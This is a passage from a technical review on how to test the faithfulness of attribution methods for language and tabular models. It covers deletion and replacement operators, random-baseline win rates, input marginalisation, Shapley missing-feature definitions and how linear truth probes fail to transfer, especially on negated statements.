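On the three datasets of short texts, deletion gives the higher win rate in two thirds of the comparisons. On IMDB, replacement gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review damages it badly, whereas replacement preserves its length. That's plausible, but they did not test it separately.

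Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, which the paper calls "anti-faithful". Gradient attribution accounts for 14 of the 18. Half of the 18 are within five points of 50%, so they may be no worse than random, but some are clearly worse, such as GPT-2's gradient attribution on e-SNLI, at 29.5%. In a few SST-2 sentences, Llama 3.1's gradient attribution ranked a word like "a" above all the adjectives and lost to every random set under both deletion and replacement.

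The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the operator. Across five prompts for SST-2, attention's win rate for GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. GPT-2 was right on 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples, about the one-third expected by chance, so its predictions there may depend very little on the sentences.

### Disagreement without strange inputs

Operators can disagree even when the model behaves normally on unusual inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) shows this with a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. Replacing feature $i$ with zero changes the output by $|w_ix_i|$, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. A feature with a large weight and a small value is therefore unimportant under the first operator and important under the second. The paper proves that the best attribution is the gradient times the input for zero replacement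 and the gradient alone for added noise.

Both answers are correct, because the operators measure different things. Deletion tests whether the selected words support the prediction by themselves, while replacement tests whether they still do so among unrelated words. An explanation could pass one test and fail the other without any measurement error. Part of the gap between operators may therefore reflect this difference, although Basu and Chakraborty treat the gap as uncertainty about the quality of an explanation.

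Picard and colleagues also compared common ways of replacing pixels in images. The methods that removed more information pushed the images further out of distribution. Text may have a similar trade-off, since a natural-looking replacement for "superb" is likely to contain some evidence of its own.

### The limits of equal size

Raw scores can be high simply because removing anything damages the output. Basu and Chakraborty also tested explanations that select steps in a model's written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering common-sense questions, the explanation's comprehensiveness was 0.95, which would seem excellent on its own, but the selected steps beat random ones only 19% of the time.

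They claim that no earlier framework tests explanations against random sets of equal size. At most, this is true of the full statistical test. *ERASER* already included a random baseline, and *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) recommended trusting an attribution method on unfamiliar text only if it scores above random. In one of its tests, attention scored 0.22 on comprehensiveness, below the 0.27 for random tokens. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) matched the number of altered tokens across types of explanation and added a random baseline that altered the same number on average.

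Size also matters when an evaluation keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. On a text of 20 tokens, a method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 16, and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 4. The first may do better only because the model sees more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct for this by raising each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

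$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the same for every method. After this correction, no method was best overall at finding tokens that preserve the output of Llama and Mistral models.

Comparing an explanation with random sets of the same size controls for damage that depends on how many tokens are missing, but not for damage that depends on which ones. Basu and Chakraborty report an example, though they do not discuss it in these terms. In a small test with GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% when the other words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with an unknown-word token. They drop this replacement operator for such models because it produces degenerate outputs. But the random sets had just as many replaced tokens, so if only the number mattered, attention's win rate should have moved towards 50%. It fell far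 below 50%, so the operator must have interacted with the particular tokens that attention selected.

### How natural the replacement text is

Basu and Chakraborty call retrieval infill an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but they also acknowledge that any intervention creates inputs the model was not trained on. Their example fits the second statement better. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which nobody writes, while deletion produces "gorgeous seductive", which is arguably closer to something a person might write. Sampling tokens from real texts roughly preserves word frequencies, like one of Shannon's early approximations to English, but it ignores word order. The main setting replaces 80% of the tokens, so little of the original grammar is left.

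They do not measure how improbable either kind of text is to the models, so their results show that the operators disagree but not which one produces text closer to natural text. *AttributionLab* (2023) provides better evidence for the general worry about unfamiliar replacements. It tested image networks for which the correct attribution was known in advance. When the replacement pixels had values the network had not seen in training, scores based on changing pixels agreed much less with the correct attribution.

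The sampled words may also carry some of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty looked for label-revealing tokens that their blacklist had missed and estimated that fewer than 0.2% of texts would receive one. This estimate assumes four uniform draws from a vocabulary of 50,000, but the operator makes 16 draws for a sentence of 20 tokens, and it draws from real examples, where common words come up far more often than most vocabulary entries. They found such tokens in 3.7% of the 490 filled texts they checked, or about 18 texts. The win rate differed by 3 points between these texts and the rest, which was not statistically significant, but 18 texts is a small sample. For AG News, the blacklist blocked no tokens.

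Stray evidence of this kind also affects the random sets, so it should mostly add noise and pull win rates towards 50%. It could explain why a high win rate shrinks under replacement, but probably not why Llama 3.2 drops below 50% on e-SNLI.

### Rewriting the text fluently

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to make the altered text fluent by having a second language model rewrite it. They masked 5% to 50% of the tokens in each training sentence and trained this editor to reproduce the original from the masked sentence and its label, such as "positive".

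The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. The editor then fills the gaps to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the classifier's answer does not change, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. A method does well if the answer changes after only a few tokens have been rewritten.

They also measured how probable each altered text was under the model being studied, Google's Gemma-2b, and counted it as OOD if it was less probable than 99% of 200 original sentences. The table shows the percentage of altered SST-2 texts that were OOD, as a range over six attribution methods.

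| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (three versions) | 0.7–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–100 | 0.6–3.4 |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Attention blocked | 62.6–80.9 | 0–0.1 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the difference between edited and masked text is very large. Results also vary widely within deletion. Although the same share of tokens was deleted for every attribution method, the proportion of resulting texts that were OOD ranged from 20% to 84% across methods. Deleting the same share of tokens therefore does not make the texts equally unusual, and a comparison based on deletion may partly measure which method's choices happen to leave readable sentences.

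The fine-tuned column is harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes the model resilient to altered text. But the threshold is set so that about 1% of ordinary sentences exceed it, and masked sentences exceed it even less often. Masked text seems unlikely to be more natural to the model than real text. Fine-tuning the model to predict labels may instead have made its estimates of how probable a text is unreliable, in which case we can learn little from the low numbers about what is in distribution.

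All seven ways of replacing tokens gave similar rankings of the attribution methods for the fine-tuned model, which is further evidence that the operator matters less for that model. For the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors gave closely matching rankings. The editors were all trained in the same way, so their agreement supports the rankings less than agreement among three independent methods would.

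The editor test leaves the deployed model unchanged and measures how few of the highest-ranked words the editor must rewrite to change the model's answer. This differs from measuring how much a word contributed, because replacing "gorgeous" with "tedious" affects the output both by removing "gorgeous" and by adding "tedious". The editor is also given the target answer, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that it may exploit the classifier's shortcuts.

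The test often failed to change the model's answer. With the instruction-tuned model on SST-2, the answer changed for about a third of the sentences when the best attribution method chose the tokens, compared with about a fifth under random selection. On AG News, no method consistently beat random selection.

### Testing a fine-tuned copy

*F-Fidelity* changes the model instead of the text. It fine-tunes a copy of the original classifier and uses the copy to judge explanations of the original. By default it removes at most 10% of an input. If an explanation marks 10 tokens in a 20-token text, the ordinary test removes all 10, but *F-Fidelity* removes two of them at random, repeats this 50 times and averages the results.

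The method was checked by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, so that the correct ranking was known. For one type of explanation on small colour images, the ordinary test tended to rank the noisier versions higher, and its correlation with the correct ranking was −0.81. With the fine-tuned copy, the correlation was 0.60. On text, the ordinary test already worked almost perfectly. Its correlation on SST-2 was 0.94 for a two-layer transformer and 1.00 for an older type of network, so there was little for fine-tuning to improve. However, ranking noisier versions of one explanation is easier than comparing different attribution methods, and these text models were far smaller than current chat models.

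Basu and Chakraborty object that the copy shows only whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs. Retrained models usually have this problem, and in the image experiments in *F-Fidelity*, the copy agreed less with the original as more pixels were removed during fine-tuning. Basu and Chakraborty's own test has a similar gap, because it runs the deployed model on texts that its users would never send. It shows whether the selected words preserve the prediction under deletion or replacement, but only indirectly what the model relied on in the original sentence.

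As a quick check before fine-tuning a copy of the model, *F-Fidelity* suggests removing 5% and then 10% of the input at random and measuring how far accuracy falls. With 10% removed, the image network's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the small transformer's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 80.9% to 73.3%. The paper therefore considers simpler tests adequate for many text classifiers. That may be true when little of the text is removed, but the win rates above come from texts that had lost 80% of their tokens.

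## Averaging over plausible words instead of deleting one

Any single substitute for a removed word can itself influence the classifier's prediction. One way around this is to try every word that could fill the gap and average the classifier's predictions, giving more weight to words that fit the context. Statisticians call this marginalising the word out.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied the idea to text classifiers. If $x_{-i}$ is a text with a gap at position $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, the prediction without the word is

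$$p(y\mid x_{-i})=\sum_{v\in V}p(y\mid v,x_{-i})\,p(v\mid x_{-i})$$

The first factor is the classifier's prediction with $v$ in the gap. The second comes from a separate word model, for which they used BERT. The word's score is the resulting drop in the log-odds of the predicted class:

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}-\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x_{-i})}{1-p(y\mid x_{-i})}$$

In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 bits. Replacing it with the word "a" instead gives a probability of 0.977. The word "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" only a 0.2% chance in that position, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

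BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and the full sum requires running the classifier for each of them at every position. Kim and colleagues therefore skipped candidates below a probability threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$, they needed 791 candidates on average, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. With $10^{-3}$, they needed only 33, and the correlation was still 0.993. Using the 100 most likely candidates at every position gave a lower correlation, 0.982, presumably because some gaps have only a few plausible fillers and others have many. Removing two words together takes much more computation, since 791 candidates for each gap make about 600,000 pairs.

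To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 film-review sentences, up to a fifth of each sentence, and measured the area under the curve of the prediction as it fell. A lower area is better, and marginalising scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for padding and 0.517 for an unknown-word token. The gap is modest, and the test favours marginalising because both use BERT to choose replacement words.

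Kim and colleagues also used human sentiment labels for individual words. In positive sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the positive words under marginalising and 64% under padding. Neutral words averaged 0.053 under marginalising and 0.175 under padding. The marginalised scores look more sensible, though not necessarily more faithful. Kim and colleagues left out the mask token because it did not appear in their classifiers' training. Hase and colleagues later found that it was one of the two least disruptive replacements. Marginalising did poorly in their comparison, though the methods were compared on unequal terms.

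Marginalising can also greatly understate how much a classifier relies on a word, because it measures what the word adds to the rest of the text. More data would not fix this. If only one word fits the gap, that word gets all the weight, and the average equals the original prediction. In "a complete waste of time", a classifier could base its whole decision on "time", and the word would still score close to zero because hardly anything else fits.

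### A score from the model's own probabilities

Most current language models read from left to right, so they don't directly give the probability of a missing word when text follows it. Shilpika and colleagues recover this probability with Bayes' rule, which lets a model supply its own replacement words.

Suppose a prompt consists of some text $a$, the token $w$ to be scored, and some text $b$, and the model's response is $r$. The score compares the probability of the response with and without knowledge of $w$:

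$$A(w)=\log\frac{p(r\mid a,w,b)}{\sum_{v}p(r\mid a,v,b)\,p(v\mid a,b)}$$

The only factor that the model does not compute directly is $p(v\mid a,b)$. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$p(v\mid a,b)=\frac{p(v\mid a)\,p(b\mid a,v)}{\sum_{u}p(u\mid a)\,p(b\mid a,u)}$$

To evaluate this, a program puts each token $v$ in the gap and runs the model over the whole sequence, which gives the probability of $v$ after $a$. The product of the next-token probabilities over $b$ is $p(b\mid a,v)$, and the product over the response is $p(r\mid a,v,b)$.

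In an invented example, the prompt is "The dog barked because it was", the response is "hungry", and only "dog" and "man" could fill the second position. After "The", the model gives "man" a probability of 0.08 and "dog" 0.02. But "barked because it was" has a probability of 0.01 after "The dog" and 0.0005 after "The man". The products are 0.0002 for "dog" and 0.00004 for "man", so "dog" gets five sixths of the weight. If "hungry" has a probability of 0.10 with "dog" and 0.04 with "man", the weighted average is 0.09, and the score is $\ln(0.10/0.09)\approx0.11$. Ignoring the text after the second position would give "man" four fifths of the weight and raise the score to 0.65.

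The blind spot remains. The sum in the denominator includes the original token's own term, so it is at least $p(r\mid a,w,b)\,p(w\mid a,b)$, and therefore

$$A(w)\le-\log p(w\mid a,b)$$

A token that the context makes almost certain can't get a high score, however much the response depends on it. Shilpika and colleagues observe that tokens with scores near zero mostly occur where the context makes the word easy to predict. They take this as a sign that a model has learned its training distribution well, but part of the pattern follows from the inequality alone.

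A score can also be negative, which means the response would be more probable on average with other tokens in the gap. A negative score for the second half of "Passage" led Shilpika and colleagues to rewrite the prompt about the Cassini probe.

Scoring every token of a 40-token prompt this way takes about two million runs with GPT-2's vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues used a supercomputer's A100 processors and suggest that future versions could sum over only the most probable tokens. This shortcut is harder with a left-to-right model like GPT-2 than with BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a gap to compute the probabilities for it in one run. A left-to-right model can list the tokens that are likely after $a$ with little computation, but the list may leave out the ones that fit $b$. In the example, "man" is much more probable than "dog" until the model processes "barked".

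The evaluation covers eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters and seven prompts adapted from benchmarks. Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with five other attribution methods on six of the models, and report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods reliably. The tests also measure how much less probable the response becomes when tokens are replaced, which is close to what the score itself computes. The score depends on the exact wording of the response, so a token that makes the model write "In 1997" instead of "1997" may score highly although the answer is the same.

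### Shapley values and missing features

Researchers who study models of tabular data, such as loan applications, have argued for years about what should stand in for a missing feature. Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time in random order, and each gets the average amount by which the team's value rises when they join. For two features, the first one's share is

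$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still get credit for the orders in which it comes early, which would help with "waste of time".

A model needs a value for every feature, however, so someone has to define its output when some are missing. The two main definitions are

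$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $\bar S$ contains the missing features. Conditional values average over records that match the known features, as input marginalisation does with words. Interventional values draw the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. Retrieval infill does something similar with words. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

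Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional Shapley values because mixing features from different records creates impossible inputs, on which a model may behave erratically. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record that combines "never married" with "husband".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for interventional values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They start from SHAP, a popular software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional average but computed the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues say the interventional average was the right quantity, because an explanation should describe how the output responds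 when someone sets an input, and setting one input to the algorithm does not change the others. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

### Two models that agree on all real data

Janzing and colleagues use a small example with two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The first model returns the first feature. We can add a second model that returns the second feature, and explain why both models output 1 for the input (1,1).

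| | First model, conditional | First model, interventional | Second model, conditional | Second model, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with the first feature known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value with the second feature known | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the first feature | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
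| Credit to the second feature | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The definitions differ when the known feature is the one the model ignores. For the first model, if the second feature is 1, the first must be 1 too, so the conditional value is 1. The interventional calculation draws the first feature independently of the second, which gives 0 half the time.

Janzing and colleagues object that conditional values credit the second feature with 0.25 even though the first model never uses it. Frye and colleagues object that interventional explanations of the two models are opposite even though the models behave identically on every record that exists.

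The problem raised by the second objection can be arbitrarily large. For any number $c$, the model $x_1+c(x_1-x_2)$ also gives the same output as the other two on all real data, so the data do not determine $c$. At (1,1), its interventional values are $(1+c)/2$ and $-c/2$, which for $c=10$ are 5.5 and −5.

Both objections are correct and unavoidable. To find out which of two inputs a model uses, you have to test it on examples where the two have different values, and the data here contain none. Interventional values can identify the input, but only by measuring behaviour that training did not determine. Conditional values can't identify it because they are computed only from examples that fit the data. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. If it ever receives the input (1,0), the first model will return 1 and the second 0, and only the interventional values reveal this difference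 in advance.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that keeps the intervention but evaluates the model only where the data density exceeds a threshold. In the example, if the calculation uses only inputs that occur, fixing either feature at 1 leaves only (1,1). This gives the conditional values again, so the compromise doesn't distinguish the two models either.

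### Experiments on each side

Frye and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 points with 20 features. All the features are noisy copies of one hidden bit, except in the 1% of points that are outliers, where the first five features copy the opposite bit. They trained a detector that found every outlier, and counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not get the five highest values. Interventional explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

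The failure occurs because splicing features from different points breaks the pattern and creates new outliers. The detector correctly flags these, so the failure does not come from erratic behavior on strange input. The interventional calculation averages over so many outliers that it no longer explains what made this point unusual.

Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct attribution for each feature to be its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, that product is the interventional value, so interventional values necessarily came closer to it than conditional ones did. Both experiments therefore depend on an assumed answer to the question in dispute.

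*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. It recommends interventional values for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the output of the bank's model. In a test on real loans, setting the features with the highest interventional values to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default faster than choosing features by their conditional values. This result also follows from the formula for linear models. The test assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that "interventional" here refers to changing the algorithm's inputs and ignores causal links in the world, such as the effect a higher income might have on someone's debts.

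A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about the particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a linear model that uses few genes, conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. However, they could also spread the credit by keeping interventional values and fitting a different linear model that shares weight among correlated genes.

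It is less clear whether audits for discrimination should use interventional or conditional values. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when the sex field changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while its conditional value stayed similar. They conclude that interventional values can hide bias. The zero is accurate about the sex field, but the network can infer sex from other fields, so an auditor would be wrong to take the zero to mean that predictions no longer depend on sex.

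Conditional values can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional values still assigned it credit because it correlates with waist size and other features in the model. Likewise, a conditional value for sex shows that the predictions are associated with sex, but not which fields are responsible or whether there is a good reason to use them.

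### When the word model is wrong

In the two-feature example, the distribution is known exactly. For text, a word model has to estimate it. If the estimate is $q$ and the true distribution is $p$, the error in an averaged prediction is limited by how much probability the word model misplaces:

$$\Big|\sum_{v}\big(q(v)-p(v)\big)f(v)\Big|\le\tfrac12\sum_{v}|q(v)-p(v)|$$

where $f(v)$ is the classifier's probability with $v$ in the gap. If 5% of the probability is on the wrong words, the average is off by at most 0.05. This is reassuring for a single gap, but less so for the logarithmic scores that Kim and colleagues use. An error that changes the average from 0.99 to 0.94 changes the log-odds by 2.7 bits, more than the padding token's false score for the comma. Errors also accumulate when there are many gaps. Kim and colleagues stopped their test at a fifth of the words because BERT's guesses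 get worse as more of the sentence disappears.

The two-feature example also shows what kind of mistake to expect. Suppose a faulty word model has seen that one feature is 1 but still gives the other a probability $\delta$ of being 0. The supposedly conditional values for the first model at (1,1) become

$$\phi_1=0.25+\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad\phi_2=0.25-\frac{\delta}{2}$$

and for the second model they are reversed. At $\delta=0$ these are the true conditional values. At $\delta=0.5$, where the word model ignores the context altogether, they are exactly the interventional ones. An imperfect word model therefore produces a mixture of the two, and lets the model's behaviour on impossible inputs back into an explanation that was supposed to exclude it.

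Kim and colleagues tried four models for choosing replacement words to explain a BERT classifier of film reviews. Choosing words uniformly gave poor explanations, and choosing them by overall frequency, regardless of context, gave slightly clearer but still misleading ones. Choosing them with BERT worked better, although "film" and "movie" got surprisingly high scores of 0.256 and 0.631 in their examples. These scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321 after they fine-tuned the word model on the review sentences.

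They regard this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. They are probably right, because the fine-tuned word model is closer to the classifier's training text. But fine-tuning on film reviews also makes "film" easier to guess, and an easily guessed word scores near zero even if the classifier relies on it, so the lower score alone can't show that the classifier ignores the word.

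Frye and colleagues directly measured the error of learned conditional distributions. They used a survey of drug use with only ten yes/no features, so they could find the lowest achievable error by counting matching records. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting the model's output from part of the input.

| Method | Error | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features drawn without regard to the known ones | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
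| Missing features drawn from a learned generator | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Network trained to predict the average output directly | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |
| Counting matching records | 0.0436 | 0 |

The learned generator removed only about half of the avoidable error, even though ten yes/no features have just 1,024 combinations. The direct method did much better. It resembles training on reduced inputs, except that a second network learns from the partial inputs and the original model stays unchanged. But the second network has to be retrained for every model, and explanations then depend on how well it approximates the average, which no one can check for text by counting matching records.

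Shilpika and colleagues avoid a mismatch between two models by taking the replacement words from the model they are explaining. The words that model assigns high probability may differ from what people write. For a prompt that begins "The police officer walked into the room", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave "customs" and "security" much higher probability than "police". They interpret this as a clue to the variety of English in the training data, but it could also be an error by a small model. Five of their eight models are tuned to follow instructions, and developers often compute the loss in such tuning only on the replies. When they do, the tuning doesn't directly train the model to predict users' words, which are the words the method has to replace.

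## Linear probes trained on one kind of text and used on another

A probe only reads the activations that the network computes on real text, so it doesn't need altered inputs as the attribution methods above do. But researchers train each probe on a separate dataset, which covers far less than the network's training text. A text can therefore be typical of what the network was trained on and still be unlike anything in the probe's training data.

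### How a linear probe works

Let $h$ be the activation that the network computes at some layer for the last token of a statement. A linear probe multiplies $h$ by a vector of weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the probe's training examples. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used this form in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* to test whether models represent truth. They trained on 1,116 statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested on another 478. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce the average negative log-probability the probe assigns to the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the network unchanged.

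They scored their probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement outscores a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones but gives the false ones higher scores.

A high AUROC on new text doesn't guarantee a usable classifier, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "true" and "false". Suppose $w\cdot(h-\mu)$ is 11 for every true statement and 9 for every false one on a new kind of text. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0 carried over from the training data would classify every statement as true.

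### Weights that the training data leave open

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the correct label is the sign of $a$. In the training data $a$ and $b$ are always equal. Consider the probes with the score

$$s=ta+(1-t)b,\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

On the training data, $s=a$ whatever $t$ is, so all these probes are 100% accurate, including on held-out examples from the same source. On text where $b=-a$, the score is $(2t-1)a$, so accuracy is 100% if $t$ is above one half and 0% if it is below. If $t$ is exactly one half, every score is zero and doesn't indicate either label.

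Janzing and colleagues' two-feature example has the same ambiguity, but here the correlation may exist only in the researcher's dataset, and ordinary text from other sources may not show it.

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, selects one of the tied solutions for reasons unrelated to the new text. The usual penalty is the sum of squared weights, which for a given score on the training data is smallest when the weights are equal. This gives $t=1/2$, the one value at which the probe is useless on the new text. Without a penalty, the solution depends on the starting weights. Every training example is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference fixed. If the weights start at random, the random seed determines whether the probe scores 100% or 0% on the new text.

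The weights that the penalty selects also depend on the size of each coordinate. If $b=ka$ in training, with $k$ positive, the smallest suitable weights are proportional to $(1,k)$. On text where $b=-ka$, the score is proportional to $(1-k^2)a$, so the probe is always right when $k=0.9$ and always wrong when $k=1.1$. Penalising absolute weights instead puts all the weight on the larger coordinate, or does not determine $t$ if the two are the same size.

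Real datasets contain such correlations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on this dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

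### What control tasks rule out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned with another reason for high accuracy, that the probe might learn the task by itself. Their control task assigns a random label to each word of the vocabulary. Every occurrence of "dog", say, gets the same arbitrary part of speech regardless of context. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so they defined

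$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, was 74.48% accurate on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations usually make it easy to identify the current word, which is half of what the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how few bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, so a probe that needs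 much data or a complicated rule scores worse.

A control task doesn't help with the two-coordinate problem. With random labels on a thousand examples, a probe with two weights would be right about half the time. Its selectivity would be about 50 points for every $t$, close to the maximum for two equally common labels. The probe has learned a real regularity that doesn't hold in the new text.

Researchers can control for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison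 outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the probes may still use other shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

### Information the network may not use

A probe can also decode information that has no effect on the network's output. In the toy example, suppose the later layers compute the answer from $a$ alone. A probe with $t=0$ reads only $b$ and is perfect on the training data, although changing $b$ would leave the output unchanged. Erasing $b$ and retraining the probe wouldn't reveal this, because the new probe would read $a$ and be just as accurate.

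Something similar happens in a large model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on several kinds of true and false text, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on the remainder. The first five directions they found this way were perpendicular to one another, and each classified every kind of text well. They also pushed activations along some of their probe directions, which raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones when the direction was specific to one kind of text, but slightly lowered it when the direction worked for all kinds. The most general probe may therefore detect something the model uses little, although pushing an activation can itself take the network off distribution.

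### Truth and negation

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent truth along a linear direction, and that probes for it transfer between datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and tested them on statements about the English meanings of Spanish words. On this transfer, the probes were 97% accurate in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the wording classifier was 49% accurate. Number comparisons and translations have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that the probes detect something related to truth.

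When the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" ones, accuracy was 7% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the larger one, compared with 0% for the wording classifier. If the first number is bigger, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false. A probe that detects whether the first number is bigger will therefore be right on all the training statements and wrong on all the test statements, just as when $b=-a$. The probes that scored 97% had been trained on both kinds of comparison, so detecting whether the first number is bigger would not have fit all their training data.

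Negation can reverse a shortcut in the same way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. Those classifiers were nonlinear, so the failure was not limited to linear probes.

Poulis and colleagues showed that whether a probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements like the one about Paris and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes' AUROC was nearly 1 on the kind of statement they were trained on and nearly 0 on the negated kind. From the middle layers on, probes trained on the same statements worked well on both kinds.

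A probe that detects whether the city and country in a statement match will classify affirmative statements correctly but get every negated one wrong, because a negated statement is true when they don't match. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about a third each, and by the middle layers the stable one explained more. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues think this describes a transitional stage in the network's processing.

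*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesised that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. The same probe on the same model can also fail at one layer and succeed at another. Levinstein and Herrmann did find probes that failed on negation, but their results don't rule out a linear probe that can handle it.

### Other tasks and kinds of lying

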